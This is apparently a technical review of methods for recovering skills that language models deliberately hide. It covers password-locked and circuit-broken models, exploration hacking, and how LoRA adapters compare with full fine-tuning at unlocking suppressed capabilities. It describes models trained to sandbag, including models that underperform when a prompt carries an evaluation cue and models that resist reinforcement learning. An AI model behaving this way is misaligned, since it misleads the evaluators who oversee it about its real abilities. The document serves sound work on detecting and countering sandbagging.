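| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
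| Cedar, programming | 44% | 48% | 53% | 50% |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 58% | 59% | 63% |
| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% | 55% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 41% | 64% | 63% |

Every recovery fraction in the table is above 1. The lowest is 1.04, for Cedar on hacking, and the highest is Oak's. The last column helps explain this. After training, the sandbagging models scored within four points of an unlocked model trained the same way. The hacking test had only 78 challenges, each worth about 1.3 points, so the small differences there mean little.

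The comparison also suggests why Oak's gain was so large. The original Llama model scored about 56% on the hacking tasks before any extra training, compared with Oak's 41% with the password. The password therefore did not restore everything that the red team's training had taken away, which shows that a password score can underestimate how much skill there is to recover. Most of Oak's gain beyond its password score was probably ability that the original model already had, and only a few points were the improvement that one demonstration gives any model.

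Finding out which models were sandbagging was harder than restoring their performance. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly before it could train them. After training, it still classified only two correctly, partly because harmless models also improved. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging from a test, but not rely on it to detect sandbagging.

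### Choosing the right task

The demonstration has to come from a task where the model is holding back. Cedar sandbagged broadly, and one demonstration of a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. This kind of transfer failed with Oak, which sandbagged narrowly.

The models' starting behaviour can explain why this result differs from Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that unlocking one subject also unlocks others. In their experiments, the model gave weak answers on every subject, including the one it trained on, so the demonstrations always contradicted its behaviour. Oak already answered reasoning questions normally, so a correct answer to one gave it almost nothing to unlearn.

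Anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, also failed in the contest. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests also fell. Earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues', had unlocked models this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the tests. If so, the earlier successes may have come mostly from this similarity and little from removing refusals.

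Taylor and colleagues give two examples of cases where an evaluator will not have a suitable demonstration. Reasoning models often develop their own style of working through a problem, and training them on another model's solutions could disrupt it. The score might fall, or rise too little, even though the skill was there. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to produce a good answer to train on. Reinforcement learning is an alternative if the evaluator can judge the results. Otherwise, the only option left is to train on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the effect carries over, an approach that failed with Oak.

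### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has an additional weakness if the model is uncooperative, because the model can avoid good answers strategically. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are equally bad, none is above average, so the scores provide no signal. Greenblatt and colleagues' weak models had a similar problem by accident, because they were imitating models that could not do the task.

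Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could produce the same effect by following a plan. They trained open-weight reasoning models to underperform on biology and programming tasks. Some did so only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation, such as the name of a software package that evaluators often use. They then tried to recover the skills with reinforcement learning. This worked on models that had been lightly trained to underperform but failed on some of the more thoroughly trained ones, whose scores stayed flat. In one biology experiment, a model's accuracy fell on questions marked as an evaluation but rose on unmarked ones. The unlocked model also improved under the same training, so the method was sound.

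Supervised fine-tuning undid the suppression in both areas where the researchers tried it. On programming tasks, the locked model passed about 20% of the tests when an evaluation mark was present and about 65% otherwise. Around 100 optimizer steps on good solutions removed the difference, even for the version that had resisted reinforcement learning. On the biology questions, ten steps were enough. Half of the biology demonstrations carried an evaluation mark, so the model learned directly to answer well when the mark was present. An evaluator who builds demonstrations from real test prompts would include such a mark even without knowing about it.

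The researchers took the programming demonstrations from a smaller model with about four billion weights and kept only the high-scoring solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues also used a weaker model's answers, but those answers were often wrong, and they only partly recovered the skill. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the quality of each demonstration matters more than the strength of the model that wrote it. If an evaluator can check answers, it seems worth filtering a weaker model's output before training on it.

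Jang and colleagues describe this recovery as a sanity check. They note that complete good examples may not exist for the skills that worry evaluators most, and they leave training on easier tasks to future work. Their locked models also reasoned openly about underperforming, and monitoring could detect them. So the experiments show that a model can defeat reinforcement learning when someone has trained it to, but not how likely a model is to do so by itself.

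### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers locked on purpose, usually with a modest amount of fine-tuning. Earlier research found that fine-tuning often makes superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. If natural suppression goes deeper, the recovery rates on locked models overstate how well fine-tuning recovers naturally suppressed skills.

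One of Greenblatt and colleagues' checks supports this objection. They trained locked models on the weak policy's answers, the same kind of poor answers the models already gave. This should have taught the models nothing, but correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so part of the lock seems to break under almost any training. The researchers reply that the effect is small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and that it is strongest after much longer training than in their main experiments.

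They also tested the objection directly by building some models that were locked from the start. All the models were tiny, with 18 million weights, and learned to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. In the weak policy, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Some models learned the strong policy first and were locked afterwards, while others learned both policies together from their first training step. Those trained on both from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but the total was still small, and all of the models eventually unlocked.

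Needing four times as many demonstrations makes little difference if one would otherwise have been enough. On a task like MMLU, though, it could raise the number from 300 to 1,200, which might be more than an evaluator has. The factor of four comes from a toy task, and nobody knows whether it would be similar in a large model.

Greenblatt and colleagues see another difference as a bigger problem for applying their results to accidental suppression. They had trained the strong policy to do the task well, so good answers were relatively easy to elicit from the locked model, even if it never gave them without the password. A skill that a model learned incidentally and was never trained to display could be harder to elicit. They conclude that their results are more informative about intentional sandbagging than about ordinary failures of elicitation.

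There is some evidence from safety training, a form of suppression that researchers did not design as a test. Several studies have removed its effects from chat models by fine-tuning on a few examples, which suggests that developers' ordinary training can be as easy to reverse as a password lock. But as Greenblatt and colleagues note, the fine-tuning may have taught the skill again, whereas entering the password proves that a locked model had it all along.

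Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons could perform well wherever it suspects training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Their own models had learned a rule about when to do badly and may have had no conception of themselves as sandbagging. Real sandbagging could be easier to catch, because a model that instead has to work out when to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning.

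Some newer test models are closer to the real problem. *Exploration Hacking* uses reasoning models that respond to signs of an evaluation, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* includes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to underperform when it saw such a sign, without a password. In each case, however, researchers still chose the behaviour and trained it into the model. Success on these models is therefore weaker evidence than failure, because a method that recovers deliberately suppressed skills may still miss natural suppression. A method that fails on them will probably also fail on deeper suppression.

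None of these experiments covers a developer who sets out to defeat fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues mention "self-destructing" models, which are designed to resist retraining for harmful purposes, but did not test any. A developer who wanted to hide a skill in a closed model could more simply interfere with the outside evaluator's training, which would run on the developer's own service.

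## How does a low-rank adapter work, and when does it learn less than full fine-tuning?

Microsoft trains low-rank adapters on at least some of its closed models, and OpenAI probably does the same. Training an adapter adjusts far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, which makes it cheaper but may limit what it can learn. On ordinary tasks with a moderate amount of data, a well-configured adapter learns almost as much as full fine-tuning. It learns clearly less when the data contain more new material than it can hold. A low rank, a poor learning rate, a very large batch or a bad choice of layers can also make it learn less.

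### The equation

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. As a text passes through the model, each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and puts this matrix in its place:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers, the parts are as follows:

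- W has m rows and n columns. It contains the original weights, which stay frozen.
- A has r rows and n columns and usually starts with random numbers.
- B has m rows and r columns and usually starts with zeros.
- r is the rank, which is normally much smaller than m and n.
- α is the scaling factor, a constant that sets how strongly the product BA counts.

Since B starts at zero, BA is also zero, and the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then changes A and B. A condenses an input of n numbers to r numbers, and B expands those into m numbers that the model adds to the output of W. An adapter of rank 16 can therefore respond to only 16 combinations of the inputs and change the output in only 16 directions.

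The two matrices together contain r × (m + n) trainable numbers. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a size found in models with seven billion weights. This matrix has 16,777,216 weights. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% as many. At rank 256 the share is 12.5%, and at rank 2,048 the adapter has as many numbers as the matrix.

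Full fine-tuning and LoRA also use the same training signal differently. At each step, full fine-tuning calculates a desired change for every weight in W. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter as a compressor of this change. The adapter compresses the change through A, which is random at first, and then expands it again, so part of it is lost. In the first step, only B changes, because A affects the output only through B, which is still zero.

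The rank makes little difference early in training. BA is the sum of r simple matrices, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. All of them start in the same random way, so the expected first update is the same for each. Dividing the sum by r gives their average, so the expected first change to the model is the same at rank 1 as at rank 256. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines Lab, the company that runs Tinker, reports early learning curves so similar across ranks that the researchers worried about a bug, though the curves separated later. An evaluator who trains for only a few dozen steps may therefore lose little by using a low rank.

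### What an adapter can represent

An adapter may learn too little because its rank is too low to represent the necessary weight change, because training fails to find that change even though the adapter can represent it, or because the adapter is attached to layers where it has little effect. Raising the rank helps mainly in the first case.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information an adapter can store by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only if training has stored something about them. On a tiny model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable number, and full fine-tuning stored about 3.95. A rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much per number as full fine-tuning, and a rank-1 adapter stored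 about 60% as much. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per number.

These figures can be used to estimate whether an adapter is big enough for a dataset. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising a typical training text takes at most about one bit per token, so memorising 64 demonstrations of 500 tokens each would take at most about 32,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about three million trainable parameters. At two bits each, it could store about six million bits, nearly 200 times what the demonstrations require. If an evaluator has only a few hundred demonstrations, they are very unlikely to fill even the smallest adapter.

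The rank also limits the form of the weight change, regardless of the amount of information, but an adapter may still be able to unlock a model. If a developer installs a password lock by adding an adapter's product BA to the weights, as the red team in Taylor and colleagues' contest did, another adapter of the same rank on the same layers, with the same A and a negated B, would cancel it exactly, although training might not find it. Greenblatt and colleagues locked their models with full fine-tuning. Reversing that change exactly might need a much higher rank, but a model can give good answers again without returning to its old weights.

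### How easily training finds a good adapter

Training may fail to find a suitable pair of matrices even when one exists. Thinking Machines Lab varied the batch size when training on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. With batches of 32, the adapter's loss was slightly higher than that of full fine-tuning, and the gap shrank as training went on. With larger batches, the gap was wider and persisted. Raising the rank did not close it, which suggests that the adapter had enough capacity but that the product of two matrices was harder to train than a single matrix.

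Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, which an evaluator can choose on OpenAI's and Microsoft's services.

The scaling factor α also affects training, and researchers disagree about its best value. Biderman and colleagues found that α should be twice the rank. When they trained an adapter of rank 256, an α of 512 worked much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab used an α of 32 at all ranks and could not improve on it. At rank 256, an α of 512 multiplies BA by 2, while an α of 32 multiplies it by 0.125. A higher learning rate can partly make up for a small α, but Biderman and colleagues report that this often makes training unstable. Users of a closed service can't see α or the rank.

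Whether a service uses ordinary LoRA or a variant probably matters less. He et al. ran more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants and found that ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of them when its settings were right. The learning rate affected the results more than any other setting. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small Gemma model, which after tuning scored about 37% on common-sense questions with every method tested.

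### Which layers the adapter changes

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes the information at each position. The 2021 paper that introduced LoRA recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later projects did the same.

Later experiments contradict that advice. Thinking Machines Lab compared a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices of Llama 3.1 8B with a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices. The two were nearly equal in size, with 0.25 billion and 0.24 billion trainable parameters, but the MLP adapter learned clearly more. Adapting the attention matrices as well brought no further benefit. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of the gain came from the MLP matrices.

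Tan and colleagues' memory test partly explains this. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, an adapter on the MLP matrices stored 51% more per parameter than one on the attention matrices. On a model with half a billion weights, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much. They point out that an MLP adapter changes the information at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

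Putting adapters only on the attention matrices would be a particularly harmful hidden choice for an evaluator. Thinking Machines Lab found that these adapters learned more slowly even on small datasets, so the evaluator could not avoid the problem by using only a few demonstrations. Microsoft doesn't state which layers it adapts.

### Code and mathematics in 2024

Biderman and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison on difficult tasks. They trained Llama 2 7B with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256, tuning the learning rate for each method. In one set of experiments, they continued pretraining the model on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In the other, they used question-and-answer pairs, about 110,000 for programming and 395,000 for mathematics. They tested programming on HumanEval, where the model writes short Python functions,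 and mathematics on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Training data | Test | Best score with a rank-256 adapter | Best score with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

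The largest adapter matched full fine-tuning on code and came within a point of it on mathematics when trained on the question-and-answer data, but it fell well behind on the much larger text collections. Full fine-tuning on four billion tokens of mathematical text already beat the best result any adapter reached.

Lower ranks did worse on code even with the smaller dataset. After four epochs, the rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of the HumanEval problems and the rank-64 adapter solved 41.7%. Mathematics was less demanding, and the rank-64 adapter reached 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English word problems are closer than programming to what the model had already seen. If so, the rank an evaluator needs depends partly on how far the skill is from the model's earlier training.

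Biderman and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning had changed the weights during the long code runs. Approximating that change accurately required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than adapters usually have. This may explain some of the gap, but it does not prove that the task required such a high rank. They acknowledge that a low-rank solution could exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find. Adding a little random noise to a weight matrix also produces a high-rank change, so high rank alone doesn't show that a change is useful.

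The adapters preserved more of the model's existing abilities. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, compared with 50.9% for the model with a rank-64 adapter. The adapters also kept the model's answers more varied and closer to the original model's. Companies usually want to preserve the original model's abilities and behavior, but an evaluator trying to stop a model from underperforming may not.

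### Similar scores from different weights

Two models can score the same on a task after very different changes to their weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on Llama models and on RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions and measures how strongly the matrix acts along each one.

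Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions. LoRA added strong new directions unlike any of the original ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. These dimensions appeared in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 mathematics adapter that the researchers examined had none.

The RoBERTa models reached equivalent accuracy on six classification tasks, so the new directions did not prevent learning, but they did cause forgetting. In one Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest new direction in each matrix to 30% of its strength cut the forgetting caused by training by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Adapters usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in a single round of training, but sometimes caused more when the learning rate was high.

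The pattern changed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Adapters of every rank then lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost the most. An evaluator who chains jobs on a closed service may unknowingly be doing something similar. The six tasks were all different, so repeated jobs on one task may do less damage. Still, an evaluator who trains on several tasks would be safer starting a separate job from the original model for each.

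### Dataset size and reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab studied when an adapter matches full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, mainly on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and part of OpenThoughts3. It tuned the learning rate for every condition and measured loss, which is less noisy than scores on test problems.

High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed almost the same learning curve. Lower-rank adapters followed it for a while and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept improving, but by less per step than with full fine-tuning. On a model with one billion weights, high-rank adapters did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

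In reinforcement learning, even adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on mathematical problems. This is consistent with how little information the grades provide. A model can learn something from every token of a demonstration several thousand tokens long, but a grade of right or wrong gives at most about one bit for the whole answer. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its grades supplied at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had about three million trainable parameters.

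The researchers confirmed the pattern on Qwen3 8B with a larger, harder set of problems. If a closed service uses a low rank without disclosing it, reinforcement fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to be much weaker, as long as the adapter covers the right layers.

### Seventy-two matched comparisons

The broadest recent comparison on realistic business tasks is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), from the company Baseten. It covers nine models: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and three Llama models with about one, three and eight billion. The training data came from four customer datasets, labelled security, leasing, support and docs, and each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. The adapters had rank 64 and an α of 32, and were applied to all the linear layers, both attention and MLP. Nine models, four datasets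 and two batch sizes gave 72 comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning had equal or lower validation loss in all 72 comparisons, but the adapters recovered a median of 98% of its improvement in loss. For example, if the original model had a loss of 1.00 and full fine-tuning reduced it to 0.50, an adapter that reached 0.51 would have recovered 98%. The medians for individual models ranged from 97% to 99%. These percentages measure improvement in loss on an ordinary task, so they are not comparable with a recovery fraction for a suppressed skill.

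O'Neill and colleagues also varied the rank from 8 to 128 on two of the models and two of the datasets. Compared with rank 64, the loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats (natural-log units) higher at rank 8 and 0.003 to 0.006 higher at rank 16. At rank 128, it was lower than at rank 64 by less than 0.001 in three of the four model-dataset pairs and slightly higher in the other. They kept the learning rate fixed throughout, so tuning it for each rank might have changed these small differences.

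The results were similar on larger models. Adapters recovered 97% to 100% of the improvement on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, about three billion of which are active at a time. Full fine-tuning and LoRA ended within 0.016 nats of each other on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, although the researchers tried only the default settings there.

### The ratio of best learning rates

LoRA generally needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but the ratio varies between studies. Biderman and colleagues recommend a rate about ten times as high. Thinking Machines Lab tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found a factor of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, it suggests a factor of around 15, based on preliminary evidence, because the adapter learns slowly until B has grown from zero. O'Neill and colleagues found a median factor of about 33, with a best rate of 0.001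 for LoRA and about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. O'Neill and colleagues tried learning rates that were mostly about a factor of three apart, so a ratio of 33 is roughly one step away from 10. The loss also changed very little near the best rates, which made the exact optimum hard to locate. They consider the ratio loosely determined and recommend carrying over the LoRA learning rate, which worked well across all nine models. The short runs may also have contributed to the disagreement, since 5,000 examples in batches of 64 give only about 78 steps.

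The ratio of LoRA's best learning rate to that of full fine-tuning also depends on how the service sets up its adapters. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows this with theory and experiments. If A starts at zero, B starts random, and the multiplier in front of BA is fixed at 1, the two rates are about the same. In the more common setup, where A starts random and the multiplier is 1 divided by the rank, LoRA's best rate was more than ten times higher. If A starts random and the multiplier is 1, LoRA's best rate should fall with the square root of the rank, so it halves if the rank quadruples.

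An evaluator who finds a good learning rate by fully fine-tuning an open-weight model can't simply transfer it to a closed service. The right conversion factor might be 1, 10 or 33, and the service doesn't disclose its base rate or the design of its adapter. A poorly chosen rate can also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA lost 3.4 percentage points at a rate chosen in advance, while full fine-tuning lost 0.2.

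### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab lists 0.70 billion trainable parameters for a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. An adapter of that rank on Llama 2 7B should be of similar size, so at two bits per parameter it could hold about 1.4 billion bits. Biderman and colleagues' largest runs used 20 billion tokens, which at one bit each is about 14 times that capacity. Their programming questions and answers contained only 73 million tokens, well within the adapter's capacity. The adapter matched full fine-tuning on this smaller dataset and fell behind on the larger one, which is consistent with the estimate.

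O'Neill and colleagues used much less data. Their largest dataset had about 15 million tokens of answers. Even the adapter on their smallest model had about 75 million trainable numbers, enough to store about 150 million bits, so it is unsurprising that the adapters recovered nearly all of the improvement.

But limited storage doesn't fully explain why adapters sometimes learn less. By the same estimate, Biderman and colleagues' rank-64 adapter could hold about 350 million bits, several times more than the programming data required, yet it scored eight points below full fine-tuning. It may have needed more training, or the task may have required a change to the weights that a rank-64 adapter can't represent.

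The researchers also measured different things. Thinking Machines Lab and O'Neill and colleagues mainly compared losses, whereas Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that LoRA performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, while O'Neill and colleagues found full fine-tuning at least as good every time. These two results are compatible, because the average difference with O'Neill and colleagues' default settings was only 0.003 to 0.008 nats, depending on model size, which would be hard to see on a learning curve.

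Batch size may also contribute to the disagreement. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) note that studies of LoRA variants report conflicting gains, often on the same tests, and argue that a reliable comparison requires careful tuning of the batch size.

### A small gap in loss and a rare skill

Loss is an average over all the tokens in the demonstrated answers, and most of those tokens have little to do with the hardest part of the task. A recovery of 98% therefore does not guarantee that an adapter learned 98% of a particular skill.

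Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains one decisive token. Full fine-tuning gives the correct token there a probability of 0.5, an adapter gives it 0.05, and the two models are identical everywhere else. Their losses at that token differ by ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.3 nats. Averaged over the whole answer, the difference is about 0.0023 nats per token, which is smaller than the typical gap that O'Neill and colleagues measured, even though the fully fine-tuned model would get the decisive token right ten times as often as the adapter.

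The share of the improvement can mislead for the same reason. An adapter could learn the format and style of the answers, which affect many tokens, but miss the reasoning behind a few difficult examples. A dangerous capability may consist of solving exactly such examples.

Biderman and colleagues found that, after training on programming questions and answers, a rank-256 adapter and full fine-tuning both solved about half of the HumanEval problems. But when the researchers sampled more varied answers and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, full fine-tuning did better with fewer than 64 attempts per problem. The two methods were level from there on.

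A gap in loss can also exaggerate the difference in skill. When O'Neill and colleagues had another model grade the answers on the customers' tasks, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. In their longer runs, validation loss rose after about two epochs while the grades held steady or improved. The models were trained on answers that had already passed the same kind of grading, so these scores measure how well the models fitted the customers' criteria and are weaker evidence of general skill.

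### Teaching new material and bringing out what is there

LoRA failed most clearly when researchers tried to teach a model a large amount of new material. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) supports the same conclusion for facts. At a fixed rank, an adapter's memory filled up as the number of facts grew, and a higher rank raised the limit.

The training method also affects how much new material a model can learn. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training examples for a small task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets. With reinforcement learning, it stored none, because it hardly ever guessed a secret and so received no reward for it.

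The results in *Bits That Count* suggest that bringing out an existing skill should require much less capacity. Even 512 demonstrations of 500 tokens each would contain only about 256,000 bits, and an adapter of very low rank could hold many times that amount. If an evaluator fails to recover a suppressed skill through a closed service, a bad learning rate or adapters on the wrong layers are therefore more plausible explanations than a lack of capacity.

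An adapter may therefore be enough to check for sandbagging. But a well-funded attacker who stole the weights could train them on billions of tokens of specialised text. Tests run through a closed service that trains adapters could considerably underestimate what that attacker could build, even if the service's settings were ideal.

None of the four main comparisons covers a model with a suppressed skill. Their models had not learned to answer badly, so training only had to improve on their best attempts. In a locked model, training also has to remove the habit of answering badly. Adapters tend to keep a model close to its original behaviour, which could preserve that habit, or could preserve the hidden skill while training removes the habit.

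## Do low-rank adapters recover suppressed skills less well than full fine-tuning?

On the evidence so far, adapters recover suppressed skills about as well as full fine-tuning. In the most direct comparison, full fine-tuning usually did slightly better on models prompted to underperform, and adapters usually did so on models with a lock trained into their weights. Most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same method. Both methods left much of the skill hidden in some of the locked models. Experiments with very small adapters suggest that training a few thousand parameters or fewer can bring out a skill the model already has, far fewer than the millions in even a rank-1 adapter on a large model.

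### Models instructed to underperform

Niyigaba and colleagues compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on two kinds of suppression. In the first, called prompted sandbagging, the prompt gave the model a reason to do badly and told it to do so, without changing the weights. In the second, the suppression was in the weights of password-locked and circuit-broken Mistral models built for *The Elicitation Game*.

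They set aside 400 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, to supply demonstrations and to choose each method's settings. They trained each model on four correct demonstrations and repeated the training five times. Under prompted sandbagging, they tested the models on other MMLU questions and on two other multiple-choice tests. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybercrime, and ARC-Challenge covers grade-school science. Because all the demonstrations came from MMLU, the WMDP and ARC-Challenge scores depend partly on how well the training carried over to other subjects.

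The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the five trials. The untrained scores are calculated from the gains the paper reports.

| Model and test | Untrained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.25 | 64.85 ± 5.23 | 68.05 ± 9.43 | 3.20 |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 24.75 | 54.10 ± 4.19 | 58.60 ± 7.50 | 4.50 |
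| Mistral-24B, ARC | 16.50 | 85.90 ± 2.81 | 86.10 ± 9.86 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.25 | 57.05 ± 10.90 | 63.55 ± 19.33 | 6.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30.25 | 48.25 ± 8.37 | 54.80 ± 14.50 | 6.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC | 17.75 | 74.40 ± 18.52 | 76.95 ± 32.40 | 2.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 47.25 | 60.10 ± 6.40 | 62.40 ± 7.35 | 2.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, WMDP | 48.75 | 54.10 ± 3.12 | 57.30 ± 2.44 | 3.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ARC | 47.50 | 78.90 ± 8.34 | 75.65 ± 11.28 | −3.25 |

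Full fine-tuning scored higher than LoRA in eight of the nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.55 points. The exception was ARC with GPT-OSS-20B, where LoRA led by 3.25 points. Full fine-tuning was ahead by 2.9 points on average across all nine.

These gaps are small compared with the spread between trials. With five trials per method, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ 5), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For Mistral-24B on MMLU, this is about 4.8 points, more than the 3.2-point gap. None of the nine gaps reaches two standard errors, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance. The closest is GPT-OSS-20B on WMDP, at 1.8.

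The consistent direction is some evidence that full fine-tuning works better. If the nine comparisons were independent and the methods equally good, one method or the other would win at least eight about 4% of the time. But the comparisons probably aren't independent. The demonstrations for all three tests came from the same source, so the three scores for each model may well describe the same five trained copies. In that case there are only three independent comparisons, one per model. A small advantage for full fine-tuning is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

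The paper doesn't report the models' unsuppressed scores, so recovery fractions can't be calculated. LoRA and full fine-tuning can still be compared, because their recovery fractions on the same test share a denominator, so the ratio of the fractions equals the ratio of the gains. For Mistral-24B on MMLU, LoRA gained 40.6 points and full fine-tuning gained 43.8, so LoRA recovered 93% as much. Across the nine comparisons, this ratio ranges from 63% to 112%, with a median of 87%. The lowest ratio is for GPT-OSS-20B on WMDP, where both gains were under nine points, so a small difference between them changes the ratio a lot.

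### Occasional complete failures

The five full fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-32B varied widely, averaging 76.95% on ARC with a standard deviation of 32.4. Four runs at about 91% and one at about 19% would produce almost exactly these figures. The model scored 17.75% on ARC before training, so the fifth run would have achieved almost nothing. The same pattern fits the model's MMLU and WMDP results. This is a reconstruction, because Niyigaba and colleagues do not publish the scores of single runs. If it is right, full fine-tuning worked on this model in four runs and failed in the fifth.

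An evaluator who trains once could easily get the bad run and conclude that the model lacks the skill, but that run would hardly affect someone who trains five times and keeps the best copy. Full fine-tuning varied more than LoRA in eight of the nine comparisons, so evaluators who keep the best of several runs would probably gain more from it than the averages suggest, while those who train only once might prefer LoRA.

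The Qwen3-32B results also cast doubt on how much the model's adapters learned from the demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues tried adding random noise to all of the model's weights, on the theory that noise disrupts underperformance before it damages the underlying skill. Qwen3-32B then scored 56.45% on MMLU, 48.95% on WMDP and 74.70% on ARC, all within a point of the adapters' scores. But on Mistral-24B, noise raised the MMLU score to only 33%, about half of what LoRA achieved.

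### Models with a trained-in lock

The order mostly reversed on the locked Mistral models. The next table adds two methods that need no training. One is prefilling, in which the evaluator starts the model's answer with a short phrase that commits it to giving the correct option, and the model continues from there. The other is to put five worked examples in the prompt.

| Locked model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Prefilled answer | Five examples in the prompt |
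|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 39.24 ± 11.90 | 28.16 ± 17.12 | 57.03 | 57.84 |
| Password-locked, instruct | 21.46 ± 11.01 | 17.78 ± 4.22 | 50.27 | 51.35 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 55.19 ± 5.24 | 58.43 ± 2.31 | 60.81 | 26.76 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 33.95 ± 10.61 | 29.41 ± 10.72 | 25.41 | 28.11 |

LoRA averaged higher than full fine-tuning on three of the four models, by 11.1, 3.7 and 4.5 points. Full fine-tuning averaged 3.2 points higher on the fourth, the circuit-broken base model. All four gaps are smaller than two standard errors.

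On the password-locked models, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning on four demonstrations undid the lock, and that mattered much more than the choice between them. With a prefilled answer, the models scored 57% and 50%, which proves they had at least that much skill, but the better training method reached only 39% and 21%. An evaluator who relied on the four demonstrations alone would have missed at least 18 points of accuracy on the first model and 29 on the second, whichever method they used.

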